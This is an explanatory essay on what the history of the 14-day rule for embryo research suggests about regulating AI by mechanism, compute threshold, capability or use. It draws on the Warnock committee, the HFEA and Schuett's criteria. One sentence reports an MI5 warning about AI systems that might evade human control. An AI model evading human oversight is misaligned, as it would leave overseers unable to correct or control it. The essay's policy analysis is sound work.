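# Lessons from embryo research law for regulating AI by mechanism or by capability

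## What does it mean to regulate AI by mechanism, and why look at embryo law?

Embryo research law governs what scientists may do with human embryos outside the body. It took shape after Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. In IVF, sperm fertilises an egg in a laboratory dish. Governments had to set limits on a science that was still developing, and they worded those limits differently. Some limited how many days a laboratory could grow an embryo, some banned a named technique, and some defined an embryo by what it could become. Scientists have since cloned human embryos and built embryo-like structures from stem cells. Wording written for fertilised eggs was hard to apply to either development, so we can now see how well each kind of wording worked as the science changed.

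Lawmakers who want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar choice. They can forbid a way of building an AI system, cap the computing power that goes into it, forbid certain abilities, or penalise only the harm it causes. Most AI rules are only a few years old, too new to show how their wording will age, while embryo law is about four decades old.

### The embryology

In the five or six days after fertilisation, the egg divides into a hollow ball of cells, the blastocyst, which begins to implant in the wall of the womb at about day 7. Implantation takes about another week. Gastrulation follows, as the cells move and sort into the three layers that give rise to every tissue and organ. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* dates its start to around day 14 and its completion to a week later. The visible sign of gastrulation is the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the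 body axis. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* dates the streak to day 15, by which point an embryo is very unlikely to split into twins. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) quotes the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which dates the start of neural development to about day 17. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes at about day 28.

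This process can also start without fertilisation. In nuclear transfer, the cloning method that made Dolly the sheep, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. British law calls this method "cell nuclear replacement". The egg can then divide much as a fertilised one does. Another route uses stem cells, which can keep dividing and can turn into more specialised types. Scientists obtain them from blastocysts or by reprogramming adult cells. Under the right conditions, stem cells assemble into an embryo model, a structure that resembles an embryo but forms without fertilisation.

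### The AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its general layout is called its architecture. Developers give the model its abilities by training it rather than by programming them line by line. During training, the network processes large amounts of data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to a target. In reinforcement learning, one training method, the model acts, receives a numerical reward and is adjusted to get more of it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A developer can estimate this total before training starts and log it as training proceeds.

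Abilities are harder to know because they come out of training, and developers find many of them only by testing the finished model. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, used to decide whether a safeguard or a prohibition applies. It might measure how much a model helps a novice with dangerous biology. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that the model has.

### Four targets for a rule

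A *mechanism rule* regulates how something is made, regardless of what it can do. A ban on nuclear transfer is a mechanism rule, and so would be a ban on training AI systems by reinforcement learning. Mechanism rules can also require a method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a technique in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward.

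A *proxy rule* uses a countable quantity to stand in for the real concern. The 14-day rule, which limits how long a laboratory may grow a human embryo, uses the number of days, and a compute threshold, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, uses the number of arithmetic operations.

A *capability rule* applies to a thing based on what it can do or become, regardless of how it was made. In embryo law, this is a potential test, a legal definition that covers any entity able to develop into a human being, whether it began with a sperm, a transferred nucleus or a cluster of stem cells. A capability rule for AI would forbid the release of any model shown in a capability evaluation to be able to give serious help with a biological weapon.

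An *effect rule* applies when something causes harm or is put to a particular use. The British committee that proposed the 14-day rule in 1984, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, also recommended that nobody transfer an embryo used in research to a woman. That recommendation restricts a use of the embryo, not the laboratory work. British ministers also favour regulating AI by its use. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Leong said for the government that most AI "should be regulated at the point of use". He pointed to data protection and equality law, which already apply when an AI system helps to decide about jobs or credit. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. The objection is fair, because a rule on uses reaches the bank that misuses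 a model sooner than the company that built it.

The 14-day rule is a proxy rule, though people often speak of it as a ban on a kind of science. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) says that nobody may grow a human embryo in the laboratory "for whatever purpose" after the primitive streak appears or for longer than 14 days, whichever comes first. Scientists may use any technique that a licence allows, provided they stop in time. The day count stands in for biological events, chiefly the end of twinning and the approach of a nervous system. It also provides a bright line, a limit so clear that anyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. Warnock defended the rule by saying that "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

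A time limit of this sort applies only to something that the law already counts as an embryo. The Warnock committee's recommendation, as Matthews and Gallego Marquez reproduce it, covered any embryo "resulting from IVF". The definition on which a proxy rule depends can therefore refer to a mechanism, and cloning later called that kind of reference into question.

The 14-day rule resembles a compute threshold, a cloning ban resembles a ban on an AI architecture or training method, and a potential test resembles a capability rule. These resemblances are loose and concern only legal form. The 14-day rule is a hard stop, while existing compute thresholds mostly add duties. Human embryos also reach the same stages on nearly the same days, so a limit in days keeps marking the same point in development. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve, so a fixed compute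 threshold corresponds to greater ability over time.

### Schuett's criteria

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) argues that lawmakers should define what a regulation covers by naming the sources of the risk they want to reduce. He advises against using the term "AI" for this purpose because it covers both game-playing programs and medical diagnosis. He sorts the sources of risk into technical approaches ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"), which correspond to the mechanism rule, the use-based effect rule and the capability rule.

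He then scores each option on six criteria, which he derives from European and American legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition is over-inclusive if it catches cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. It is precise if one can clearly tell whether a case falls under it. It is understandable if people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it, and practicable if they can do so with little effort, from information they normally have. It is flexible if it can accommodate technical progress. In the table, "yes" means that the definition meets the requirement.

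| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett calls his scoring of the existing AI definitions "necessarily subjective", and the same caution applies to the rest of the table. The capability column looks too generous. He gives it a "yes" for precision based on examples such as the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks. The abilities that worry AI lawmakers now, such as skill at hacking, come in degrees, so somebody has to choose the test and the pass mark. Schuett acknowledges the difficulty when he discusses artificial general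 intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He reasons that the emphasis may have to shift from techniques to capabilities because nobody knows which technique would produce AGI, but he doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. He suggests naming precursor abilities instead, and offers "recursive self-improvement", defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", which, read literally, covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

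Definitions by mechanism have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An engineer can apply Schuett's sample definition of reinforcement learning, "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function", in minutes. But it also covers harmless game-playing systems and misses dangerous systems trained another way. Schuett rates its flexibility "unknown" because nobody can tell whether today's techniques will still be in use. He notes that a broader definition would last longer but be less precise. The drafters of cloning bans faced the same trade-off.

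Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, as in a regulation for facial recognition systems that police forces use and that rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition excludes some harmless systems, but it also creates a loophole that he does not discuss. A police force could avoid the regulation by buying a facial recognition system trained by a different method.

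He answers the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time by saying that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that a loose definition merely leaves the drafting problem to judges. He grants that lawyers from common-law countries may be happier with that than he is. British judges had to deal with such a problem when cloning arrived.

Schuett's comparison does not include proxies. By his criteria, a compute threshold would do well on precision and practicability, since developers can track how much compute they use. It would do badly on inclusiveness, because it could cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Its flexibility would depend on someone revising the number.

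Regulators must choose how specific a rule should be, as well as what it targets. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues contrast principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with detailed rules, which are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. Britain's 1990 embryo law set a specific 14-day limit on embryo research from the outset, but left a licensing authority to approve individual projects.

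### The Warnock precedent in the AI debate

Two people named Harding have brought this history into the argument about AI. Baroness Harding of Winscombe is a Conservative member of the House of Lords. Verity Harding led global policy at the AI company DeepMind and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University.

Baroness Harding called the Warnock inquiry "a British model" for a global technology that aroused both hope and fear, in a debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament). The debate followed a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. She argued that the inquiry had settled what ought to be done at a time when embryos survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government and studies what they do, and she wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists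 to work out what they *should* do. On 26 January she asked directly for a similar commission on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The minister praised the institute's research but did not take up the request (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

Three days later, Lord Hunt repeated her argument in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief. He added that the Warnock framework had given British fertility research a competitive advantage. Another peer thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable and backed her commission instead.

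Some of the history in these speeches is wrong. Lord Hunt credited Warnock with setting a standard for IVF long before science made it possible, but Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was four years old when the committee first met. The figure of two days is also too low, since *Human stem cell-based embryo models* records that IVF methods in the 1970s already carried embryos to the blastocyst stage. The committee's 14-day limit was ahead of the science, however. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *the warnock report and the 14 day rule*, researchers needed more than 30 years to keep an embryo alive in culture for 13 days. Lawmakers who set a limit on AI today would have to guess how much room it left for further development.

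Verity Harding's *AI needs you* (2024) has chapters on the Warnock inquiry, the United Nations' outer space treaty and the early internet. Harding is concerned with who gets to make decisions about AI, and told TIME that "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone." She argues for a collaborative approach over purely top-down regulation.

Both women admire the Warnock process more than the form of the rule it produced. Baroness Harding mentioned the 14-day rule as one example of the committee's work, but she asked the government for a new committee. A similar inquiry could win public trust and still write a bad rule, because its members would have to decide whether to name a technique, count an input, test for an ability or wait for a harm.

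## Why did embryo law settle on 14 days?

The 14-day limit first appeared in an American report, five years before the Warnock committee proposed it. US regulations barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) from funding research on human IVF until an ethics board had advised on whether the work was acceptable. The department received an application from Vanderbilt University in 1977 and passed it to the board. After Louise Brown's birth in July 1978, the head of the department asked the board to consider the ethics of IVF as a whole. The board held eleven public hearings, received more than 2,000 pieces of correspondence, and reported in May 1979.

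The HEW Ethics Advisory Board agreed in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) that a human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person. It called IVF research ethically acceptable, by which it meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". One of its conditions was that nobody sustain an embryo in the laboratory past the stage at which implantation is normally complete, which it put at 14 days after fertilisation.

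The board did not explain why research should stop at the end of implantation. Its consultants had suggested several other limits. Leon Kass opposed creating embryos for research and any invasive work on existing ones. Charles Curran placed the start of truly human life two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation. Samuel Gorovitz thought sentience, the capacity to feel, was what mattered. That standard would have allowed research for several more weeks, but he preferred to stop near the point where cells begin to differentiate. A 14-day limit is close to what Curran and Gorovitz wanted, but it allows research that Kass opposed.

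The 14-day limit never became law in the United States. A second advisory committee recommended it in 1994, according to *The 14 Day Embryo Rule*, but Congress again did not legislate.

### The Warnock committee

The British government appointed Warnock's committee in July 1982. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one developmental biologist, Anne McLaren. According to the Baker Institute (2022), the committee spent its second meeting on an embryology seminar because members wanted to understand the science before deciding where to set a limit.

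The science did not supply one. In the Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the members describe development as a continuous process in which no stage matters more than another. They concluded that biology gave no single point after which a laboratory should stop, but that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The organisations that gave evidence had proposed a range of answers:

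| Proposed limit | What happens at that stage | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Implantation begins | Some of the groups giving evidence |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
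| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The neural tube begins to close | People who judged research by whether an embryo could feel pain |

In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the sociologist Franklin (2019) reconstructs the decision from government files. The committee spent all of 9 November 1983 on embryo research. It began with a tally of the letters received so far, of which eight supported IVF and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos. One briefing paper called the possible cut-off points "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that a technical breakthrough could overturn the rationale for any of them. In December the members chose 14 days. According to the minutes, some believed that scientists widely regarded this as a reasonable limit. The minutes also note that implantation would be complete by then and the primitive streak just starting to form.

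Warnock had told the committee's staff that she had no personal objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, thought Warnock accepted a cut-off because public feeling made one necessary.

### How good are the reasons?

The published report gives most weight to individuality. An embryo can hardly split into twins once the primitive streak appears, so the Warnock Committee treated the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development and set the limit slightly earlier. On this view, an embryo at day 10 is not yet a particular human being because it could still split into twins.

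The possibility of twinning does not show that an early embryo isn't an individual. A flatworm can regrow from either half, but it does not follow that there was no individual flatworm before somebody cut it. And a person who objects to destroying an embryo because it could become a child has no reason to object less because it could become two. The timing of twinning is also less clear than the argument requires. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, an opinion piece opposing embryo research, notes that splitting may occur as late as day 21 in very rare cases, and that a rival model puts twinning much earlier than the standard account does. The twinning argument would permit a three-week limit if the late cases count, but only a much shorter one if the rival model is right.

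Another argument for the limit is that an embryo with no nerve cells cannot feel pain, so research cannot hurt it. The committee heard this from utilitarians, who judge an act by the balance of benefit and harm. A 14-day limit is safe by this standard, because the first trace of the nervous system appears about three days later. But the argument would support day 16 equally well, and on the utilitarians' own reckoning a limit close to day 20. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law, notes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) that the 1984 report never explicitly gives this as a reason for its limit. People added it afterwards, including Warnock (2017) herself, who recalled that the committee chose a number of days after which, as it understood, the embryo developed faster towards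 having a spinal cord and a central nervous system.

The Americans chose implantation as their marker, which is odd for research embryos because, as Montgomery observes, an embryo in a dish never implants. Implantation was useful in Britain partly for diplomatic reasons, because a 14-day limit was close to what the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians had asked for.

The remaining reason, and the one Warnock stressed most in later life, is the need for a limit that anyone can check. "Law needs certainty", she wrote. If the law had named only a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could reply that it was developing unusually slowly, and a court would need expert evidence to decide each case. An inspector can check a limit in days using only the laboratory's records. Warnock also argued, in a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague,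 that if the committee had relied on a developmental point, another scientist would have proposed a different one and called it more important.

This is a strong argument for having a number, but it does not favour 14 over 12 or 16. Warnock conceded that the figure could have been different, "though not very greatly different". Croft told Franklin that the justification was "tortuous", and that the point about individuality had persuaded most members that 14 days "was as good a cut-off point as any".

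People who cared about different things could all accept 14 days because it fell after implantation, before the primitive streak and well before any nervous system. No single argument leads to that number. The limit also barely restricted scientists at the time, since they were decades away from being able to keep embryos alive in the lab that long.

### The dissents

Even so, seven of the sixteen members disagreed with some of what the report said about embryo research. Three of them, including the neurologist John Marshall, opposed all experiments on embryos. They argued that an embryo has a special status because, unlike a sperm or an egg alone, it will grow in the right surroundings into someone whom everybody accepts as a person. They denied that a ban would stop progress against infertility, citing heart transplants, which surgeons had improved by trying to save each patient and never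 by planning for one to die. They also predicted that doctors would start collecting more eggs than a patient needed, so that "spare" embryos would no longer really be spare. They expected the time limit to erode and wrote, in the same volume that proposed it, that people were already asking to go beyond the fourteenth day.

Another four members accepted research on embryos left over from IVF treatment but objected to making embryos for research. They thought it inconsistent to grant the embryo a special status and then create one that had no chance of being born. The majority replied that a spare embryo that nobody will transfer to a womb has no chance either, so its origin makes no moral difference. They added that nobody can study fertilisation without sometimes producing an embryo. Thirteen members supported some research, but only nine supported research on embryos made for the purpose.

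A limit in days does not resolve the objections of either group of dissenters. If an embryo matters because it has the potential to become a person, it matters from the first day. The rule does not save any embryos either, because no research embryo may be transferred to a woman, so one that reaches the limit has to die. The limit did assure worried members of the public that development would go no further than a fixed point. *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (BMJ, 2021) calls the rule "a clever fudge" between incompatible views of the embryo.

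The Baker Institute quotes Warnock as seeing no use in recommending laws that Parliament could never pass. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, she called the fixed number of days the only reason the proposals got through. Montgomery argues that legislators can vote for the same limit for independent, even conflicting, reasons. That makes a proxy rule easier to pass. It also makes the rule harder to update, because its supporters never agreed on which concern the number stood for and so have no common standard for judging whether a different number would do as well.

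### Drafting the limit

The government published the report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984), but Parliament took six more years to legislate, and until then British embryo research was regulated only voluntarily. When a bill came forward, members could choose between banning the research and permitting it within limits. Montgomery argues that the 14-day limit also helped to contain the debate. Some members raised fears about experiments on beings that could feel, and ministers could answer that no embryo that developed was under discussion.

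The committee had recommended a plain count of days, but the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* put the biological marker first. Section 3 provides that no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The section also provides that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than the end of a 14-day period that begins on the day the eggs and sperm are mixed, not counting time in frozen storage. The limit is therefore the appearance of the streak or the end of the 14 days, whichever comes first.

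Suppose a laboratory mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March. That day counts as the first, so the period ends at the end of 14 March. If the streak appears early, on 12 March, the scientists must stop then. If no streak has appeared by the end of 14 March, they must still stop, because the law treats it as present by then. If they freeze the embryo on 5 March and thaw it a year later, they can still use the remaining days.

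The 14-day count prevents researchers from defending longer research by saying that an embryo developed slowly, which was the defence that worried Warnock. But if someone found a way to make embryos grow faster, a count alone would let research run past the stage that had troubled people. Making the primitive streak a limit as well prevents this. The streak would be hard to enforce as the only limit, because Montgomery calls it a potentially ambiguous term, and an inspector could prove that it had appeared early only if somebody had looked at the embryo and kept evidence. In ordinary cases, then, the count mostly sets the limit, and the streak covers embryos that develop unusually fast.

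Both the clock, which started with the mixing of eggs and sperm, and the Act's definition of an embryo still depended on fertilisation.

### Licences, inspectors and the HFEA

The committee called a new licensing body by far its most urgent recommendation, and warned that without one, none of its other recommendations, including the 14-day limit, would have any practical effect. It wanted this body to be independent of government and of research institutions, with a chair who was not a doctor or scientist and many other lay members. The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes as the first regulator of its kind in the world.

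Nobody in Britain may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, so the law respects the embryo from the first day, not just from day 14. Until day 14, the HFEA weighs each research proposal against the respect due to an embryo. After that, according to Montgomery, the HFEA cannot allow the research, however valuable it might be.

Each research licence covers one specified project. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the HFEA must also judge the work to be "necessary or desirable" for a purpose on a statutory list, which originally included treating infertility and understanding miscarriage and congenital disease. The Warnock Committee had proposed that applicants explain why they could not reach their goal without human embryos, and state roughly how many they would use, where the embryos would come from, how many days they would keep them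 and how they would dispose of them. One named person would be responsible for the project, and inspectors would visit regularly and check the records. Inspectors have to rely on those records to know how many days an embryo has been kept, because they cannot read a date from the embryo itself. Warnock pointed out that the HFEA's duty to inspect includes making sure the records are unambiguous.

Criminal law backs up the inspectors. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* allows up to ten years in prison for doing something that no licence could authorise, which includes keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit.

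The HFEA can refuse a project that stays well within the 14-day limit, but only Parliament can extend the limit. Parliament has been more willing to change other parts of the system. In 2001, according to the notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, regulations added stem cell therapies and the treatment of serious disease to the list of permitted purposes but did not change the time limit.

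## Why did the 14-day rule last, and is it lasting now?

For its first 26 years in British law, the 14-day rule prohibited something nobody could do. When the rule began, scientists could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. *Mechanisms of human embryo development* explains that conventional culture methods support growth only until about the point of implantation. The record before 2016 was nine days, and seven was far more common, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days*. A 2008 bioethics textbook, quoted in BlueSci (2017), called five or six days "a limit not likely to be exceeded soon".

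The law probably did not cause the delay, although it could in theory have discouraged laboratories from paying to develop a method they could not fully use. Licensed British scientists could grow embryos through the whole second week, but hardly any embryo survived far into it. If the law had been the obstacle, scientists would have been destroying healthy embryos at day 14 long before 2016.

### The 2016 experiments

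On 4 May 2016 two teams reported growing human embryos for about 13 days. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz led one at the University of Cambridge, and Ali Brivanlou led the other at Rockefeller University in New York.

Their method came from work on mice. In *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*, Morris (2017), a former member of the Cambridge group, writes that the group wanted to watch a mouse embryo establish its front and back, which happens out of sight during implantation. By 2012 the group had found that the culture fluid needed serum from human umbilical cords, and that the embryo needed to attach to a gel of the right stiffness, coated with proteins such as collagen. About 80% of the mouse embryos attached, and around half of those formed structures resembling the normal next stage. After refining the method, the group taught it to Alessia Deglincerti at Rockefeller so that a second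 laboratory could test it on human embryos.

Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues (2016), in *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo*, grew donated blastocysts in a dish without any tissue from a mother. Every other day from day 6, they preserved some of the embryos and stained them to identify the cell types. Of 91 blastocysts, 70% attached to the dish between days 7 and 8. By day 8, the cells that give rise to the body had separated from a neighbouring layer that helps to form the yolk sac. By day 10, the embryos had two cavities with a flat, two-layered disc between them, as is normal at that age. By day 12, the outer cells were forming the small spaces that a mother's blood vessels would enter in a pregnancy, although the two cavities now looked collapsed.

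The Cambridge embryos passed the same landmarks. In *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*, Shahbazi and colleagues (2016) also used stem cells to study how the first cavity opens. They found that it opens when cells acquire distinct ends and rearrange themselves around a central space.

Accounts differ on when the work stopped. Deglincerti and colleagues give day 14, while Morris writes that both teams stopped before 14 days. Part of the difference may come from how laboratories count days, since an embryo 13 days after fertilisation is in its fourteenth day under the 1990 Act. A laboratory that calls the day of fertilisation "day 0" and stops on "day 14" has gone a day over the British limit.

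The Cambridge team risked prison if it continued past day 14. The Rockefeller team did not, because the limit never became federal law in the United States. Since 1995 Congress has barred the National Institutes of Health from funding research that harms embryos, but the Rockefeller team used a foundation grant and the university's private money. It still stopped at day 14, citing guidelines from the US National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's professional society.

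The team had little to gain by continuing. Deglincerti and colleagues report that the eight embryos they examined at this last stage no longer corresponded in any interpretable way to normal development, and they suspected that the flat culture dish was the cause. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics infers from the 2016 papers that growth beyond day 14 has probably been possible for almost ten years. That may be true of keeping cells alive, but these results make it doubtful for useful research.

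Methods have improved since then. *Mechanisms of human embryo development* describes a three-dimensional gel that supports human embryos up to the start of gastrulation. Other scientists have grown monkey embryos to about day 27, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cautions that nobody can yet do this reliably and that the technique may not work for human embryos. In 2026 the Council said that British embryos are destroyed at day 14 because of the law and no longer because of the technology. The rule therefore began to restrict research sometime between 2016 and 2026, probably nearer 2026.

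### Proposals to move the limit

The first calls for change came on the day the experiments were published. The Independent reported demands that the government consider a longer limit. A commentary published alongside the Rockefeller paper argued for revisiting the rule. Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* lists Amy Wilkerson, a Rockefeller administrator responsible for research support, as one of the commentary's three authors.

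The first British review, a workshop held by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, advised no change. Summarising its conclusions in 2017, Jonathan Montgomery wrote that the participants had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer, and that Parliament was unlikely to act without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", as quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

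Next, in May 2021, the ISSCR revised its guidelines to move the growth of human embryos past 14 days from prohibited research to research that scientists may carry out under substantial oversight. Under the new guidelines, scientists still should not attempt it unless national law allowed it and the public broadly supported it. Nature Biotechnology's *The next debate on embryo science* (2021) described the old prohibition as "now open for discussion", which is more accurate than saying that the ISSCR had approved the research.

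The ISSCR dropped the 14-day limit without setting another. Under its guidelines, a review committee in a country without a legal limit could approve 30 days, or 60. A long-standing member of the society called this open-endedness "unnecessarily risky" in the blog post *Weekly reads*. The omission is easy to explain, because members who agreed that 14 days was too short could still disagree about every later stopping point. But it left the society without a fixed limit, which had made the original rule easy to enforce.

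Later proposals all restored a numerical limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In November 2024 the board of the HFEA decided to recommend a longer limit to the government, and favoured 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, explained the reasoning in *The Embryo and the Regulator*. Some people had objected that scientists should first finish studying the second week, which they had only just reached. The board replied that later stages would yield different knowledge, for instance about how congenital diseases begin. It also argued that if the law allows research on embryos at all, scientists ought to learn as much as possible from each one. Embryos for research have become scarcer, with annual donations falling from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, according to an estimate cited by the Nuffield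 Council on Bioethics.

The HFEA's proposal would keep the present system up to day 14. Between then and a new limit of 28 days, each team would have to persuade a licensing committee that it needed a particular number of days, and would receive the shortest period in which it could answer its question.

In July 2025, eighteen scientists and ethicists argued for a 28-day limit in the journal *Nature*. De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues (2025), in *Human embryo research*, called their article a road map. In passages that *Weekly reads* quotes, they gave three reasons for stopping at 28 days. Neural-tube closure is a visible marker, donated tissue from abortions becomes much easier to obtain after that point, and the body plan is largely complete, so scientists can study many organs separately without a whole embryo. They worded the limit as "28 days, or neural-tube closure", which pairs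 a number of days with a biological event, much as the 1990 Act does.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. A team wanting to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for its project, which the HFEA would make an enforceable condition of the licence. A team with permission to reach day 19 would break its licence if it continued to day 20, even though the national maximum would be 30 days. Inspectors could check both limits from the same records, but the public could no longer tell from the statute alone how long a given laboratory may keep an embryo.

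The 14-day limit and its criminal penalty still apply under British law. De Los Angeles and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had announced no plan to change the law.

### Did the rule ever constrain anyone?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, responded to the 30-day recommendation by questioning whether the 14-day limit had ever been a moral constraint. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that the limit had little if any effect on scientists while they could not culture embryos for that long, and that they began asking for an extension once they could. She suggests that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". On this view, the decades of compliance before 2016 are no evidence that the rule worked, because scientists could not yet have broken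 it.

She also distrusts how scientists argue for extension, because the public hears about the benefits of longer research from the people who want to do it. She recalls that scientists once promoted embryonic stem cells as a source of cures for all manner of diseases. Some of the people who want the extension also advise on it. Zernicka-Goetz, whose laboratory developed the culture method, and the geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge both helped write the *Nature* proposal. Lovell-Badge also chaired the group that revised the ISSCR guidelines, reviewed a draft of the Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing on the science, and welcomed its final recommendation. None of this was hidden, few people know the subject well enough to advise on it, and Lovell-Badge said in 2016 that the question was not one for scientists alone. But the overlap makes the successive recommendations less independent of one another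 than a reader counting them might assume.

*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, takes the opposing view that the rule succeeded because it was clear and stable and fostered public trust, and urges care in changing the rule. A rule can reassure the public without stopping any experiment, as this one did in 1990, and there is some evidence that the reassurance still matters. Many participants in the Nuffield Council's public discussions saw the rule as "a strong basis for public acceptance of the science", according to the Council's report as quoted in *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), a LifeNews article from the campaign group Right to Life UK.

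The American record is the best evidence that the rule influenced scientists as well as the public. The Rockefeller team used private money in a country without a federal limit, yet it observed the 14-day limit. This doesn't show that a norm alone was enough, because a university committee had approved the project and the consent procedure for embryo donors followed the National Academies' guidelines. Scientists who ignored those guidelines would have risked their approval and their supply of embryos. Still, these institutional pressures produced the same stopping point without criminal penalties as a British statute that carries a ten-year prison sentence.

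Smajdor is right about the years before 2016, when the rule could not have been tested, but her argument is weaker for the years since. In its 2025 review of published research, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no study in which anyone had grown a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where the law might allow it. Jones (2016), *A further step towards a less human future*, had criticized that year's experiments and thought it likely that "some scientists somewhere" would go past the limit. The review covered only a sample of the literature, and a team that broke the rule might keep quiet about it. Technical difficulty may also explain part of the result. Still, no team has reported reaching day 20, although the first to do so would have had a famous result to publish.

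### Erosion or orderly revision?

Three of the dissenters on the Warnock committee predicted in 1984 that the limit would erode. Scientists have since reached the limit, and official bodies have then recommended moving it. So far, this sequence fits the dissenters' prediction, but it also fits the view of the current proposals' supporters that the law is being updated properly, through evidence, public discussion and a vote in Parliament.

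The order of events is one way to tell whether the rule is eroding. It would be erosion if laboratories had gone past day 14 first and lawmakers had then legalised what they were doing. In Britain, the regulator and its advisers have instead asked for permission while the prohibition remains in force. The ISSCR is a less clear case, because it removed its prohibition just as the prohibition was beginning to matter and put no other limit in its place.

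A review should also be able to end in refusal. The 2017 workshop shows that this one could, at least then. However, the workshop's objection was that the science was not ready, and such objections disappear as methods improve. A refusal despite plain benefits, because the embryo's status outweighed them, would be much stronger evidence that the limit has moral force. No British review since 2016 has produced such a refusal. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics said earlier in 2026 that it aimed to lay out options and not to advocate for a particular outcome, but in December it advocated a 30-day limit.

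In the public discussions that fed into the council's report, most participants wanted a fixed legal limit, but they differed on where to put it, and the organisers did not ask them to vote. According to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), 129 people from 21 groups took part in community conversations, and about 100 more attended a Citizens' Summit of six sessions in February and March 2026. The council can fairly say that its proposal keeps the fixed limit most participants wanted, but not that they chose 30 days.

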